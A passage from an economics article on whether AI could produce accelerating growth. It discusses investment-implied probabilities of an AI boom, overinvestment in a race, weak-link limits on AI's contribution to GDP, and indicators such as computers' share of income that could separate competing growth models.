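| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

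They call the last row a singularity, but an extra 58% over seven years averages less than 7% a year, about a third of Nordhaus's threshold. After 2030, booms keep arriving at random, and the AI sector's expected growth is constant at about 7% a year. Growth is therefore faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating once AI makes up most of the economy.

Only the size of the first boom comes from the investment data. The 50% probabilities are an assumption that represents maximum uncertainty. The long-run probability of 4% comes from share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a real return of about 8% on shares, and infer from a dividend yield of 1.06% that dividends must grow by 7% a year. If investors required a return 2 percentage points lower, the same calculation would give a probability below 3%.

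The investment could also be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter compare it with the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Even without a bubble, companies in a race may overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending. But a race could leave the country with less useful capital, and less growth, than total investment suggests.

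The GDP estimates also depend on a more doubtful assumption. The model adds AI output to all other output, so AI never becomes less valuable as it becomes more plentiful. If production has weak links, Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite software implies that even unlimited AI output would raise GDP by only about 3% at a σ of 0.5, unless AI took over tasks that people or other machines do now.

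The companies presumably expect that. If AI merely got better at what computers already do, and tasks were strong complements, customers would soon spend a smaller share of their income on AI. The companies would then struggle to recover a sevenfold increase in investment since 2022. The spending is therefore some evidence that managers expect AI to take over new tasks, but it doesn't show whether they expect it to take over every task, the condition that determines whether growth explodes.

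### Observations that would separate the models

If Nordhaus's model or the task-automation model is right, signs of it should appear in ordinary economic data well before growth takes off. Testing the other accelerating models requires more specialised evidence. The table lists the observations that best distinguish the models.

| Observation | Rises under | Flat or falling under | Latest evidence |
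|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio, adjusted for quality | Improving capital | Steady growth | Fell slightly in 2000–12 |
| Computers' share of income | Improving capital; task automation, if computers take over many new tasks | Task automation, if computers only improve at old tasks | 3.0%, down from 4.3% in the late 1990s |
| Human work per unit of output, along a whole supply chain | None | Machine workers, where it falls to zero | No regular measure |
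| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Faster task automation | Task automation at its past pace | Near 2% since 1950 |
| Speed of software progress with the same people and chips | AI research with r above 1 | AI research with r below 1 | No public measure |

Computers' share of income is the most useful of these for the next few years, because cheaper computing can raise or lower it depending on what the computers do. A rising share would count against the view that AI will become a small part of the economy as it gets cheaper. It would fit both Nordhaus's model and rapid task automation, and the capital-output ratio could then help tell them apart.

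For machine workers, the tracker uses capital's share of income along the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a device for $100, of which $30 goes to its workers, $30 to the owners of its capital and $40 to suppliers. If the suppliers split their income equally between workers and owners of capital, capital's share along the chain is 50%. At 100%, machines make the device and everything that goes into it, so the industry could multiply without hiring anyone. This could happen in one industry long before it affected national growth. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

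But when tasks are weak links, capital's share of income can stay constant while automation advances. It stays at 35% in the earlier example, where firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. Counting the hours of human work that go into each machine would be a better test, because those hours have to fall to almost nothing before machines can reproduce themselves. Falling hours alone wouldn't be enough, because ordinary productivity growth reduces them too. Investors would also need to be able to buy a machine that does a whole job for less than the break-even price.

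AI research could accelerate with even fewer visible effects. If companies improved their software without adding chips, they would need no extra electricity or equipment, and the tracker's indicators might barely move. Experiments that hold people and computing power constant, like those Ho and Whitfill propose, would reveal more than national statistics.

People and ideas, unlike steady growth, implies that TFP growth will slow if research effort grows more slowly and AI does not replace the missing researchers. With a research returns ratio r of 0.32, research effort that grows by 4.3% a year supports TFP growth of about 1.4%. If growth in research effort fell to 1% as populations stopped growing, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.3%. Continued TFP growth at the old rate would then suggest that something else, possibly AI, had replaced the missing researchers, so a constant growth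 rate could hide a large contribution from AI.

In national data, models based on machine workers or AI research look the same as steady growth until machines can do the necessary work at a low enough price. Jones and Tonetti's three long-run outcomes also look alike for 75 years if past patterns continue. To tell them apart sooner, economists would have to study the tasks that are hardest to automate.
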